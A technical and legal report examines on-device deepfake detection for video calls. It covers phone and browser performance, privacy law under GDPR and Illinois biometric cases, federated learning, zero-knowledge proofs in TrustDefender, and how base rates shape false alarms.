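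Nobody seems to have published timings of a deepfake detector running on a phone during a video call. There is also no standard test for detectors that must work within a device's computing limits, according to *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026). Such a test would have to measure call quality as well, because a detector could run fast enough by making the app drop frames.

### Battery and heat

The energy used by background effects gives an idea of how much continuous detection might use. *Smart at what cost?* estimated how much energy networks that pick out people or objects would use during a one-hour video call at 15 frames a second. The average was 27% to 31% of a 4,000 milliamp-hour battery, depending on the chip, but a few very heavy networks raised it, and the median was only 11% to 15%. At two frames a second, the median network would use about 2% of the battery in an hour, which most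 users would probably accept.

Those estimates are five years old, but a newer phone doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The researchers found that newer chips ran a network faster but drew more power, so each frame took about the same energy. The type of processor made a larger difference. A signal processor, the kind Qualcomm has since developed into its NPUs, was on average 5.7 times faster than the CPU and 20 times more energy-efficient, partly because it used 8-bit numbers.

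Heat becomes a problem in long calls because phones have no fan. When the chip gets too warm, the phone lowers its clock speed. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) points out that this can increase the total energy used, since each task takes longer. Nachin and colleagues' timings can't show the slowdown from heat because they ran each network only 200 times, which took about a tenth of a second for MobileNetV3 on the S25 Ultra's CPU.

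Tests with much heavier workloads show roughly how bad the slowdown could get. In *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026), repeatedly running a language model cut an iPhone 16 Pro's speed by 41.5% from its peak and a Galaxy S24 Ultra's by 15%. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026), a phone continuously training a language model settled at about half its initial speed. A two-minute rest helped, but the phone slowed down again within minutes.

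A detector that examines two frames a second produces far less heat than either task, but the call also produces heat. If competition from the call doubled the detector's processing time and heat doubled it again, EfficientNet-B0 would need 69 milliseconds per frame on the Galaxy A55. At two frames a second, that is 138 milliseconds of processing per second, so the detector would easily keep up. At 15 frames a second, it would need 1,033 milliseconds and fall slightly behind. MobileNetV3-Small would need 382 milliseconds at 15 frames a second, so it would keep up.

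Even a hot mid-range phone probably has enough computing power to give a warning after about five seconds. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* suggests switching language assistants to a smaller model when the phone gets hot. A detector could instead examine fewer frames. At one frame a second instead of two, a ten-frame average would take ten seconds, and the user should still get the warning before most transfers.

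### Getting access to the frames

Even a fast detector can't work if the operating system blocks its access to the call's video. The simplest place for a detector is inside the call app, which has already decoded the frames and tracks which video belongs to which caller, but only the app's developer can add it there. A phone maker can instead build the detector into the system software, as Honor does.

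Other developers have to capture the screen. Android asks the user for permission first, and the call app can block the capture, leaving a black area. On an iPhone, the user has to start a screen broadcast, as with Trend Micro's detector. The part of an app that receives the broadcast runs separately and is limited to about 50 megabytes of memory, according to developers. EfficientNet-B0 takes up about 21 megabytes at full precision, so it could fit, but ViT-Base would take up 86 megabytes even with 8-bit weights. *DeFakeQ* describes a way to compress ViT-Base to 31 megabytes. Such strong compression might matter more here than on a phone where the detector is part of the system.

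Screen capture also gives the detector worse input. The call app has already scaled the video to fit the display, so a face in a group call may be very small. The screen also shows the user's own face, so the detector has to determine which face belongs to whom. If the user switches to another app to make the payment, the caller may disappear from the captured video.

### Running a detector in a browser

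Many laptop calls take place in a browser. The web page running the call can read its own decoded video frames, and so can an extension if the user gives it access to the page. The browser runs both in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer. *Empowering In-Browser Deep Learning Inference on Edge Devices with Just-in-Time Kernel Optimizations* (2023) explains that the sandbox protects the system from malicious code but also keeps web pages from using the fast mathematical libraries that ordinary programs rely on.

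Developers have three main ways to run a detector in a web page. WebAssembly runs compiled code on the CPU at close to normal speed, WebGPU lets the page use the graphics processor, and WebNN, a newer interface, can also give the page access to the NPU. The detector can run in a web worker, a background thread that keeps heavy computation from freezing the page, according to *WebLLM* (2024).

Browsers have become much better at running neural networks. In tests for *Moving Deep Learning into Web Browser* (2019), common image networks were too heavy to run on the CPU alone, and a large one called VGG16 exhausted the graphics memory available to the browser. By contrast, Pascu and colleagues' plug-in for detecting fake speech runs on a single CPU core.

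More recent measurements come from language models, so they are only a rough guide to face detectors. *LensLapse* (2026) tested three small models in browsers on an M1 Max, a fast Apple laptop chip. The smallest, with 14 million parameters, took 66 milliseconds with WebAssembly and 63 with WebGPU, which uses the graphics processor. The largest, with 160 million, took 316 and 134. The graphics processor made little difference for the smallest model because other work took most of the time. When the CPU was slowed to imitate a cheap laptop, a model with 70 million parameters took 233 milliseconds with WebGPU. WebAssembly slowed by a factor of about 4.2, so the same model would take roughly 530 milliseconds, slightly too long for two frames a second.

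The browser sandbox slows a model down, but not enough to rule out a detector. In *GenomeOcean Anywhere* (2026), a model for genetic data ran in Chrome at 71% to 76% of its speed in an ordinary program. The researchers also measured a fixed delay of about 2.3 milliseconds each time the page sent work to the graphics processor and waited for the result. That is long for a network that needs only a fraction of a millisecond, but hardly noticeable when a detector checks two frames a second. Part of the slowdown comes from checks that stop a page from reading memory outside its own area. With these checks turned off, the browser-style code in *Llamas on the Web* (2026) sometimes ran faster than code written for a particular Intel graphics processor.

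Browser support for WebGPU and WebNN still varies. Firefox added WebGPU on Windows only in July 2025, with version 141, according to a reference in *What Browsers Do in the Shaders* (2026). The references in *Characterizing WebGPU Dispatch Overhead for LLM Inference Across Four GPU Vendors* (2026) list WebNN as a candidate recommendation in 2024, one stage short of a finished web standard. A developer can't assume that every user's browser offers either, so the detector also needs a WebAssembly version small enough to run on an ordinary CPU. On phones, most video calls take place in separate apps, and a web page can't access their video frames.

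## What keeping the video on the device protects

A detector can run entirely on the user's phone and still send data to its developer, such as a score after every call or a crash report. The table compares what a company might receive from a 20-minute call. All the amounts except the one for the full video are based on a detector that examines two frames a second.

| What leaves the phone | Amount | What it reveals |
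|---|---|---|
| Full video | 225 MB | The caller's face, the room and anything else in the picture |
| Compressed face crops | 60 MB | The caller's face and expressions |
| Face features, 512 numbers per frame | 4.9 MB | Often who the caller is and roughly what they look like |
| Scores | 10 KB | When the call took place and whether the software suspected the caller |
| Error report | A few kilobytes, or whole frames | Whatever the developer chose to include |

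Features are the numbers a network calculates from a picture before it produces a score. A person can't interpret them, but software can often turn them back into a face. Features from the first few layers are the easiest to reverse because they still follow the layout of the picture. Deeper layers keep less detail, though sometimes enough to identify someone. In *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2018), Mai, Cao and colleagues rebuilt faces using only the output of a face-recognition network. At a setting that wrongly accepts one stranger in a thousand, the recognition system matched about 95% of the rebuilt faces to the original photograph and about 58% to a different photograph of the same person.

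Mai and colleagues attacked a network designed to tell people apart. Dong, Wang and colleagues found in *Implicit Identity Leakage* (2023) that ordinary deepfake detectors also learn to distinguish people, although nobody trains them to and they could in principle discard identity. Norman and Farid's detector uses identity by design, since it runs every frame through the face-recognition network ArcFace. A developer who uploads features instead of pictures should therefore protect the features as carefully as pictures.

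Nobody can reconstruct a face from a detection score, but a score linked to an account name records that software flagged a particular person as a possible deepfake, and the software may have been wrong.

Error reports are an easily overlooked way for video to leave the device. A crash report may include part of the program's memory, and a detector's memory contains the latest video frames. A button for reporting false warnings helps the developer most if it sends the clip that caused the warning, but that clip shows a genuine caller, who is usually not the person pressing the button.

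### A face cannot be replaced

People can't replace their face the way they can replace a leaked password. The Illinois legislature gave this as a reason for its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. In *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America* (2026), a federal appeals court ruling, Judge Lee quotes the legislature's finding that "once compromised, the individual has no recourse".

Many people already have photographs online, so the harm from a leaked call depends on what it adds to them. It adds little for an executive with hours of interviews on YouTube, but 20 minutes of a private person's speech and changing expressions would be good material for a fake. Footage from a gesture test would be better still, because it shows the face from the side and partly covered, and Mittal and colleagues improved their face swap by training it on more varied pictures. Leaked recognition features create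 a separate risk, since whoever has them can search other photographs for the same person.

The detector usually examines the face of the other caller, who may never learn of the check. If the phone keeps the frames in memory for a few seconds and then deletes them, the other caller loses very little privacy, because the user is already looking at the same picture.

### Whether European law treats a detector as biometric

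Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), video of a recognisable person is personal data. Article 9 adds stricter rules for some kinds of personal data, including biometric data that a company processes in order to identify a person uniquely. To process such data, the company needs one of a short list of exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent. Article 4 defines biometric data as data produced by specific technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics that allows or confirms their unique identification. According to Recital 51, photographs do not automatically count as biometric data.

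A detector that judges only whether a face is synthetic isn't used to identify the person, so it is probably outside Article 9. The European Data Protection Board's Guidelines 3/2019 on video devices support this reading with the example of a shop that adjusts its advertisements to the age and gender of the customers on camera. Article 9 doesn't apply if the system only sorts people into groups, but it does if the shop creates face templates to recognise returning customers, even without knowing their names.

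Article 9 covers detectors that confirm an identity, such as one that compares the caller with stored pictures of the real finance chief. Norman and Farid's method compares the caller only with the same caller a few seconds earlier, so it needs no stored picture. But it creates recognition templates to do this, much as the shop does for returning customers. No court seems to have decided such a case. A developer can avoid the question by choosing a detector that looks for seams or flicker.

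A detector outside Article 9 is still subject to the rest of the GDPR. A company that uploads frames needs a legal basis, has to inform the caller and may collect only the data it needs. A private person checking a call from a relative has none of these duties, because Article 2 exempts purely personal or household activities. The exemption doesn't cover an employee checking a business call. The developer's position is less clear if the software runs locally, since the developer decides how it works but never handles a frame.

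Sending even a score off the device may also trigger the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which requires consent before anyone accesses information on a user's device, unless a service the user requested strictly needs it. According to the European Data Protection Board's Guidelines 2/2023, an app can often use information produced on the device without triggering this rule, as long as it stays there. The rule may apply once the app sends out that information or anything derived from it.

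#### Storage under the user's sole control

European regulators have long preferred biometric systems that leave the data with the person it describes. The Board's Opinion 11/2024 on facial recognition of airport passengers concludes that such a system could comply if only the passenger holds the template, for instance on their phone. Central storage could also comply if only the passenger holds the key that decrypts the template. The Board rejected versions in which the airport or airline controls both the storage and the keys.

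France's data protection authority, the CNIL, similarly treats face and fingerprint unlocking on private phones as a household activity if the user freely chooses it. The biometric template must also stay encrypted in an isolated part of the phone, and apps must receive only a pass or fail result.

These opinions support on-device detection, but they cover a somewhat different situation. The passenger and the phone's owner each control data about their own face. On a video call, the data describes the caller but the device belongs to the receiver, so local processing gives the caller no control. The detector can make up for this by storing nothing, which leaves no template for anyone to control.

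### Face data on the phone under Illinois law

The Illinois act applies to scans of face geometry, regardless of how EU law classifies them. Rosenstengel sets out its main definitions in *Hazlitt v. Apple Inc* (2021). A "biometric identifier" can be a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of the face, but not a photograph. "Biometric information" is information based on such an identifier and used to identify a person. A company that possesses either must publish a policy on keeping and destroying it, and a company that collects either must first inform the person in writing and obtain a signed release. That person or their legal representative must give the release, so a user who taps "Start detection" can't give it on the caller's behalf.

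The act lets people sue without waiting for a regulator and sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Until a 2024 amendment, a company could face damages for every scan. At two frames a second, a 20-minute call produces 2,400 crops, and if each had counted as a negligent scan, a single caller could have claimed $2.4 million. The amendment limits each person to one recovery. According to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026), a federal appeals court ruled in April that the limit also covers cases already pending. A service that wrongly scanned 100,000 people could still owe at least $100 million.

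Phone software can scan a face without the manufacturer receiving the result, and the act doesn't directly address this situation. Three cases about phone features have depended on whether the manufacturer then possesses or collects the data.

| | *Barnett v. Apple* | *Hazlitt v. Apple* | *G.T. v. Samsung* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | Fingerprint and face unlocking | Grouping faces in Photos | Grouping faces in Gallery |
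| Whose face | The user's | Anyone in the user's photos | Anyone in the user's photos |
| Can the user turn it off? | Yes | No, according to the plaintiffs | No, according to the plaintiffs |
| Could the company reach the data? | The plaintiffs alleged no storage on Apple's servers | Yes, according to the plaintiffs | The plaintiffs alleged no specific means of access |
| Result | Dismissed; appeal failed in 2022 | Allowed to proceed in 2021 | Dismissed; appeal failed in 2026 |

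#### Why Apple won one case and not the other

In *Barnett*, an Illinois appeals court held that users capture their own fingerprints and faces, using the phone as a tool. Users could turn the features off and delete the data. The court rejected the plaintiffs' argument that Apple collected the data because its software did, saying that this "equates the product with the company".

The plaintiffs in *Hazlitt* alleged that the Photos app left users with less choice. They said that it scanned every photo automatically, that users could neither stop it nor delete the resulting "faceprints", and that only Apple could access them. Rosenstengel had to accept these allegations as true when deciding whether to dismiss the case, and found that they amounted to possession by Apple, even though the faceprints were in the phone's own memory. The proposed class included people who had merely appeared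 in a photo on someone else's device. A caller examined by a detector on the other person's device is in a similar position.

In the Samsung ruling of August 2026, the federal appeals court held that the act requires control of the data, and that control of the software is not enough. *Hazlitt* had seemed to make a user's lack of choice decisive. The Samsung plaintiffs also complained that they couldn't turn the scanning off, and they alleged that the manufacturer had complete control. But they didn't allege that the templates had left their phones or that Samsung could view, change or use them.

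To explain the difference, Judge Lee describes a camera lucida, a prism that projects a scene onto paper for an artist to trace. The artist may fill a portfolio with accurate portraits, but the prism's manufacturer doesn't control them. He finds the reasoning in *Barnett* closer to the act's wording than the reasoning in *Hazlitt*. His ruling binds federal courts in the region but not Illinois state courts, and the state's supreme court has not decided the question.

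#### Encrypted copies on a company's server

The case against Apple continued because some faceprints leave the phone. Judge Rosenstengel certified three classes of iPhone users in June (Bloomberg Law, *Apple iPhone Users Win Class Certification for Biometric Suit*, 2026). At an August hearing, Apple argued that it could not have broken the law because the data is fully encrypted once it leaves the device (Swift, *Apple battles over encryption protections for biometrics in US Photos app case*, 2026).

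Rosenstengel rejected this on September 30. She considered Apple to be in control of the copies it syncs to its servers because it can lock, move or delete them, even if it can't read them (Rijo, 2026, *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*). She left for trial whether Apple controls the faceprints that stay on users' devices, and whether faceprints are scans of face geometry. Nobody disputes that Apple had no written policy for this data and didn't ask Illinois users for written consent.

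If other judges follow Rosenstengel, a developer couldn't avoid the Illinois act just by encrypting face data before storing it on a server. The European opinion on airports, by contrast, allows central storage under a key that only the passenger holds. Rosenstengel's reasoning could also apply to sealed server hardware, although it would be harder to argue that a developer controls a clip the server deletes within seconds than a permanent copy.

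#### Whether a detector scans face geometry

The court in the Samsung appeal assumed for the sake of argument that face templates count as biometric data, but did not decide the question. In the lower court, Judge Lindsay Jenkins had ruled in 2024 that Samsung's software fell outside the act because it could recognise faces but not identify individuals. Bloomberg Law's *Samsung Avoids BIPA Suit Over Photo Gallery Facial Recognition* (2024) describes this as one of two grounds for her decision. This defence fits a real-or-fake detector even better because, unlike Samsung's software, it doesn't group pictures of the same person.

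Rosenstengel's September order also helps developers on another point. The Photos app cuts a "face crop" out of each picture before it calculates a faceprint, as a detector does before it calculates a score. She ruled for Apple on the crops and removed the class of users whose claims depended only on them. The use of landmarks is less legally certain, because a detector that aligns the face with several dozen points does measure its geometry, even if only to straighten the picture.

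The maker of a check that runs entirely on the phone and keeps no template therefore has two defences in Illinois: it doesn't control the data, and the data probably isn't biometric. A company that runs detection on a server has only the second. Four lawyers at Mayer Brown, in a September 2026 commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, advise companies to create and store biometric data only on the user's device and to keep no means of accessing it. They also suggest letting users turn the feature off and delete the data, and seeking consent anyway where feasible. Their advice is meant to reduce liability for companies facing such lawsuits, but it also protects callers.

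### When a scanner reports what it finds

Keeping the video on the phone doesn't guarantee privacy if the phone reports its conclusions. Abelson, Anderson and 12 other security researchers made this argument in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), in response to proposals for client-side scanning, in which software on a person's device searches their files and alerts someone else to a match. Apple had just announced such a system. iPhones would have compared photos bound for iCloud with a list of known images of child sexual abuse. After about 30 matches, Apple's staff could have examined the matching pictures and reported the user. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

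A scanner on one of the devices in an end-to-end encrypted conversation reads the content before encryption or after decryption, so whoever receives its reports learns something the encryption was meant to hide. The user can't easily tell what the scanner is looking for. The company that installed it can change the target with an update, and a government can order the company to do so. Abelson and colleagues also warn that scanners make mistakes, that determined criminals can evade them, and that the extra software gives attackers another way into the device.

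Client-side scanning becomes surveillance when a third party learns the result. A deepfake detector that warns only its user does not share the result, and the user can ignore the warning. Antivirus programs have scanned private files on this basis for decades. Apple drew a similar distinction in 2021, when it was preparing a feature that recognises nude pictures in children's messages. It had planned to notify the parents of younger children in some cases, but removed the notifications before release, so the feature warned only the child.

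Critics reply that a tool that warns only the user can be a first step towards one that reports to others. In May 2024, Google demonstrated a feature that would use a model on the phone to listen for signs of fraud during calls and warn the user. Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, called it dangerous because the same software could later be used to look for whistleblowers or people seeking reproductive care. Once a detector has access to every call, a developer would need very little new code to send its scores off the device.

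There would be legitimate reasons to send the detector's warnings off the device. Before refunding a fraudulent transfer, a bank might want to know whether the customer had ignored a warning. An employer might want a record of suspicious calls, and Trend Micro's detector for company phones already logs what it detects. But each record would also contain information about a caller who may be genuine. The reply to Abelson and colleagues therefore holds only as long as the design makes reporting difficult.

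The safest detector has no network access of its own. Android's Private Compute Core works in roughly this way. It runs sensitive features in an isolated part of the system, and a separate program, whose code Google has published, fetches their updates. A detector there could receive a new model but would have no direct way to send out a frame. It should also delete each frame after scoring it and keep only the few scores it needs for its average.

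Error reports need their own rule because they are the most likely reason for video to leave the device. The phone should leave frames out of crash reports and send a clip only after showing the user what it contains. The user can't consent for the caller, so if the caller is a real person, the developer should get their agreement too. Users should be able to switch the detector off, and outsiders should be able to check its network traffic. Pascu and colleagues have published the code of their browser plug-in for detecting fake speech, so anyone can verify that it sends no audio.

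### Improving a detector without collecting calls

A detector that sends nothing also teaches its developer nothing about new fakes. Federated learning is a partial solution. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2017), McMahan, Moore and colleagues describe how many phones can train one network together while their data stays where it is. A server sends the current network to a group of phones. Each phone trains it briefly on its own examples and returns only the changes to the weights. The server averages them, giving more influence to phones with more examples:

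new weight = old weight + Σ (nₖ / n) × Δₖ

Here Δₖ is the change from phone k, nₖ is its number of examples and n is the total. If the change from one phone with 30 examples would raise a weight by 0.02 and the change from another with 10 examples would lower it by 0.02, the server raises it by 0.01.

#### What the changes reveal

The changes can leak the examples. For example, a unit might multiply inputs of 0.2 and 0.7 by two weights and add a constant, called the bias. Training calculates how strongly each weight and the bias should change, which is called its gradient. Each weight's gradient equals the bias's gradient multiplied by that weight's input. If the bias's gradient is 0.5, the weights' gradients are 0.10 and 0.35. Anyone who sees all three gradients can divide 0.10 and 0.35 by 0.5 to recover the inputs exactly.

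In a CNN, such a unit usually receives features, not pixels, but an attacker can still reconstruct the picture. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) describes a method that starts with a random picture, calculates the gradients it would produce, and alters the picture until its gradients match the real ones. The result can closely resemble the private picture. The attack works best when the phone trained on one picture or a few, because training on more pictures at once mixes their gradients together.

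Secure aggregation hides each phone's contribution from the server. Suppose two phones' updates would change a weight by 0.02 and 0.05. The phones share a random number, say 7.31, which the first adds to its change and the second subtracts. The server receives 7.33 and −7.26. Neither number alone lets the server work out a phone's change, but together they add up to the correct total of 0.07. With thousands of phones, the server can infer little about any one of them from the total.

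Differential privacy protects users further by limiting how much any one phone can change the network and adding random noise to their combined contributions. This suits a keyboard that learns common phrases better than a detector that has to learn new fakes. If 50 people in a million encounter a new face-swap tool, its traces will appear in very few contributions, and the noise is designed to obscure such rare details.

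#### The missing labels

The main obstacle to federated learning for deepfakes is a lack of reliable labels, not privacy. To train on a call, the phone needs a label for whether the caller was real, and usually nobody provides one. If the detector trains on its own predictions, it reinforces its mistakes. Users could label calls, but a victim may discover a fraud only days later, after a detector designed to protect privacy has deleted the frames. Fraudsters could also join the training with their own phones and label their fakes as genuine.

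Developers can avoid most of this by making the fakes themselves. They can obtain a new face-swap program, as the 404 Media reporter did, and record calls with consenting volunteers. They may need only a few recordings, since three labelled clips improved the Shanghai researchers' detector. For most developers, buying the software that fraudsters use would probably be simpler than training a detector on victims' phones.

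### TrustDefender and proof without the picture

Sometimes another party has good reason to rely on the verdict. For example, a company might approve a large transfer only if the employee's device had checked the call. A plain message that the caller was genuine is easy to forge, and sending the frames as evidence would give up the privacy of local detection. Islam, Vo and Rane (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, propose a system, TrustDefender, that sends a zero-knowledge proof instead. They designed it for virtual and augmented reality headsets, but the idea could also apply to phones.

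TrustDefender's detector is a small CNN that takes a face crop of 224 by 224 pixels. It has four blocks, each of which applies three-by-three filters, normalizes the results and halves the width and height of the feature maps by pooling. A layer of 70 units then combines the output of the last block, and a final unit gives the score.

Islam and colleagues trained the network on about 120,000 frames from two public collections, FaceForensics++ and UADFV, and from videos they found online, setting aside a tenth of the frames for testing. They report an accuracy of 95.3% in one place and "over 94%" in another. They give no false positive rate and no results on fakes from unfamiliar tools, and they don't say whether frames from the same video appeared in both training and testing. MesoNet, which also has four convolutional layers, did no better than guessing on Celeb-DF++. The 95.3% is therefore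 weak evidence of how well TrustDefender's network would detect a new face swap.

#### How the proof works

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check that a calculation was correct without seeing its private inputs. For example, suppose a tiny network computes 3a + 2b. The user publishes the result, 22, and wants to prove that it came from this formula without revealing a and b. Software breaks the formula into two multiplications and one addition, then turns the values at each step into a short proof that all the steps are consistent. A verifier can check the proof but can't tell whether the inputs were, say, 4 and 5 or 2 and 8, which both give 22.

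TrustDefender does this for the whole CNN. A program called EZKL converts the trained network into a long list of such steps, known as an arithmetic circuit. It also creates a proving key, which the headset uses to make proofs, and a verification key, which others use to check them. The private input is the frame and every number the network calculates on the way to its verdict. The headset sends only the verdict, real or fake, and the proof. No one can make a valid proof for a verdict the network would never give without breaking the underlying cryptography.

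#### Three different times for one proof

The paper's figures for speed contradict each other.

| Where in the paper | Time to make a proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the implementation | 150 ms | 50 ms |
| Table of results | 15 s | 7 s |
| Discussion of limitations | About 25 s | Not given |

All the measurements come from a university computing cluster. Islam and colleagues attribute most of the seven-second verification time to reading files and loading settings. A verifier that kept its key in memory could take less than a tenth of a second, which would fit the figure of 50 milliseconds. The gap between 15 seconds and 150 milliseconds for making a proof is harder to explain. They suggest that graphics processors and other improvements could cut the time to a tenth, but that would still be 1.5 seconds. The 150-millisecond figure may cover only part of the work.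 The results table and the discussion of limitations both give times of many seconds, so those are safer to plan with.

Proving ten frames one after another would take two and a half minutes at 15 seconds per frame, and more than four minutes at 25 seconds, which is too slow for an immediate warning. A company could still wait for a proof of one frame before approving a transfer, but a phone might not be able to produce it in a reasonable time. The proving key is 1.32 gigabytes, more than 60 times the size of EfficientNet-B0 at full precision, and a phone is much slower than the cluster.

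The proofs are small, at 23 kilobytes each, and the verification key is 346 kilobytes. A compressed face crop is about 25 kilobytes, so sending a proof instead saves almost no data, and its only real advantage is that nobody sees the face. Islam and colleagues compare the proofs favourably with sending 30 uncompressed frames a second, not with sending a compressed crop.

#### What the proof leaves out

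The proof hides the picture but reveals that a check took place and what the result was. TrustDefender is designed to send both to a "regulatory body", so it is a scanner that reports its findings, although it reports much less than Apple's would have. The design also allows for human review of unusual results, but Islam and colleagues don't explain how a person could review a frame that never leaves the device.

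A more basic gap is that the proof covers only the calculation. It shows that the network produced the verdict from some image, but not that the image came from the call, just as the result 22 could have come from either pair of numbers. A fraudster who controls the device could run the network on an old photograph of the finance chief and obtain a valid proof that the network classified the face as real. An employee who wanted to skip the check could do the same with a selfie.

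To close this gap, a trusted party would have to vouch for the frame. A call platform that can decrypt the video could sign a cryptographic fingerprint of each frame. The device would then prove that its private frame matches the signed fingerprint, and that it cropped and resized the frame correctly before running the network. Each check would make the circuit larger and the proof slower. On an end-to-end encrypted call, the platform could sign only the encrypted data, so the device would also have to prove that it had decrypted the data and decoded the video correctly.

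## How many false alarms users would get

Almost every video call is genuine, so a detector that rarely makes mistakes can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one call in 100,000 is fake, and the detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls. In a million calls, it would catch 9 of the 10 fakes but also flag about 10,000 genuine calls, so only about one alarm in 1,100 would be true.

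Nobody seems to have measured how many video calls are fake. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) suggests that fewer than one video in a million may be a deepfake. That figure covers video in general and predates today's cheap tools for making deepfakes live, so a rate of one fake call in 100,000 is only an assumption.

Layton, Tucker and colleagues, in *SoK*, give the general formula:

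share of alarms that are true = p × T / (p × T + (1 − p) × F)

Here p is the share of calls that are fake, T is the share of fakes the detector catches, and F is its false positive rate. When fakes are rare, the share of alarms that are true is close to p × T / F. Catching every fake instead of 90% would raise this share by only a ninth, while halving the false positive rate would almost double it.

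For half of the alarms to be true in the example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or nine genuine calls in a million. A developer could hardly confirm such a rate, because to be 95% sure of it they would have to run the detector on about 330,000 genuine calls without a false alarm, and Celeb-DF++ has only 590 genuine videos.

### Why a better test score can make a worse alarm

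Layton and colleagues applied the formula to a call centre that receives 4,400 calls a month, about four of them with deepfake voices. They compared two speech detectors, the first with an equal error rate of 4.1% and the second with 25.5%. At its usual threshold, the first detector would catch all four fakes but also flag 1,182 genuine calls, so about one alarm in 300 would be true. The second would catch only two fakes, but about one in 200 of its alarms would be true. The paper reports 38 false alarms for the second detector, but this must be an error, because its false positive rate of 8.8% implies about 390.

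Layton and colleagues raised a third detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.99. The false positive rate fell from 36.2% to 0.99%, and an alarm became almost 20 times as likely to be true. But the share of fakes caught fell from 95.9% to 53%.

Video detectors can also have false alarm rates above the 1% in the example. *Stop My Dancing! Understanding, Detecting and Attributing Motion-Aware Deepfake Videos* reports that its full detector wrongly flagged an average of 4.1% of genuine items in tests with unfamiliar generators. The paper recommends using the detector to choose videos for closer review, not to remove them automatically.

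Despite these ratios, a single user would see few false alarms. At a 1% false alarm rate per call, someone who makes one video call a day would see one about every 100 days. If users answered every alarm with a two-minute call to a known number, they would together spend about 37 hours for each fake caught. A large fraud costs far more than that time is worth, so an alarm that is nearly always wrong can still be worth having if people keep acting on it.

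### Checking throughout a call

The 1% above applies to a whole call, but researchers usually measure the rate for single pictures or short clips. A phone that checks continuously examines many clips. A 30-minute call has 180 ten-second windows. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of windows and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.99¹⁸⁰ = 84%

To keep that chance at about 1%, the detector could flag only about 0.006% of genuine windows, or one in 18,000.

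In practice, errors are correlated between windows, as they are between single frames, because the face, light and camera stay the same. If a detector flags a genuine caller in the first minute because their skin looks artificial, it will probably flag them again in the twentieth. The table shows four ways a detector could flag an average of 1% of genuine windows.

| Genuine callers affected | Share of their windows flagged | 30-minute calls with a false alarm |
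|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 84% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 50% | 2% |
| 1% | 100% | 1% |

The more the errors are concentrated in certain people, the fewer calls have a false alarm, but those people trigger one every time. A user whose mother is among the affected 2% would see a warning whenever she called and would soon learn to ignore it, which would help a fraudster who impersonated her. Because the rate per call depends on how the errors cluster, a developer can't calculate it from the rate per clip alone, and has to run the detector on many complete calls with many different people.

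The software can also warn the user only after two flagged windows in a row. If errors are independent, this cuts the chance of a false alarm in a 30-minute call from 84% to about 1.8%. Requiring three in a row cuts it to about 0.02%. But this barely helps when the detector wrongly flags half of a real caller's windows, because three flags in a row are almost certain to occur somewhere among the call's 180 windows. Averaging scores over a longer period barely helps in this case either.

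Confirmation also delays true alarms. Suppose the detector flags only 30% of the windows in calls faked with a new face-swap tool, and each window is again independent of the others. A single-window rule would warn the user within the first minute in 88% of such calls, while a two-window rule would do so in only 33%. Confirmation works better when it uses a different kind of evidence, such as a second model on a server or a gesture by the caller.

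### Checks that a suspicious user starts

When the user starts the check, as on Honor's phones, the detector examines calls that are much more likely to be fake. If one such call in 100 is fake, 10,000 checks include 100 fakes. At the same rates as before, the detector catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 genuine calls, so about 48% of its alarms are true.

| Checked calls that are fake | Alarms that are true | Fakes among calls with no alarm |
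|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 1 in 990,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 1 in 980 |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 1 in 90 |

The 48% is probably too high. People may become suspicious because the picture is blurred, badly lit or out of sync with the sound, and these conditions also cause false alarms. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of such calls, only 15% of its alarms would be true.

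If the check ran only when the user was suspicious, a convincing fake would go unchecked. The phone could instead start the check itself when the risk is higher, for example when an unknown account calls or when the user opens a banking app during the call. That would raise the share of fakes among the checked calls.

### What a score means, and for whom

Some products show a confidence score with the verdict, as Reality Defender's plug-in for Teams does. A score is calibrated if it matches the share of items that are fake, so that 80% of the items scoring 80% are fake. But developers usually calibrate scores on collections with many fakes. If half of the items are fake, a score of 80% means that the evidence is four times as likely to come from a fake as from a real item. When only one call in 100,000 is fake, a call with the same evidence has about a one in 25,000 chance of being fake.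 When one in 100 is fake, the chance is about 4%. In either case, a user who reads "80% likely to be fake" would greatly overestimate the chance that the call is fake.

The same score can also be more likely to be a false alarm for some faces than for others. In *An Examination of Fairness of AI Models for Deepfake Detection* (Trinh and Liu, 2021), one detector wrongly flagged genuine faces as fake 14.0% of the time for women and 7.7% for men. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (Brown and Russell, June 2026) describes an attempt to correct such differences without retraining the detector or asking people their sex or ethnicity.

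Face-Feature Tuning gives a small network the detector's score and the features that ArcFace calculates from the same face. The network uses labelled examples to learn when the detector tends to be wrong. For example, if the detector gives high scores to genuine faces with a certain appearance, the network lowers the scores of similar faces.

Brown and Russell tested the method on Xception and on the much smaller MobileNetV3-Small. They used software to sort the faces into 14 groups, one for each combination of two sexes and seven ethnic categories. The gaps in the table are differences between the highest and lowest groups, in percentage points. The "unfamiliar" fakes come from Face2Face, a technique they left out of training.

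| MobileNetV3-Small | Accuracy | Accuracy in worst group | Gap in false positive rate | Gap in fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar fakes, before | 92.9% | 91.7% | 5.7 | 15.8 |
| Familiar fakes, after | 95.8% | 94.0% | 5.4 | 14.9 |
| Unfamiliar fakes, before | 47.8% | 27.8% | 65.0 | 42.4 |
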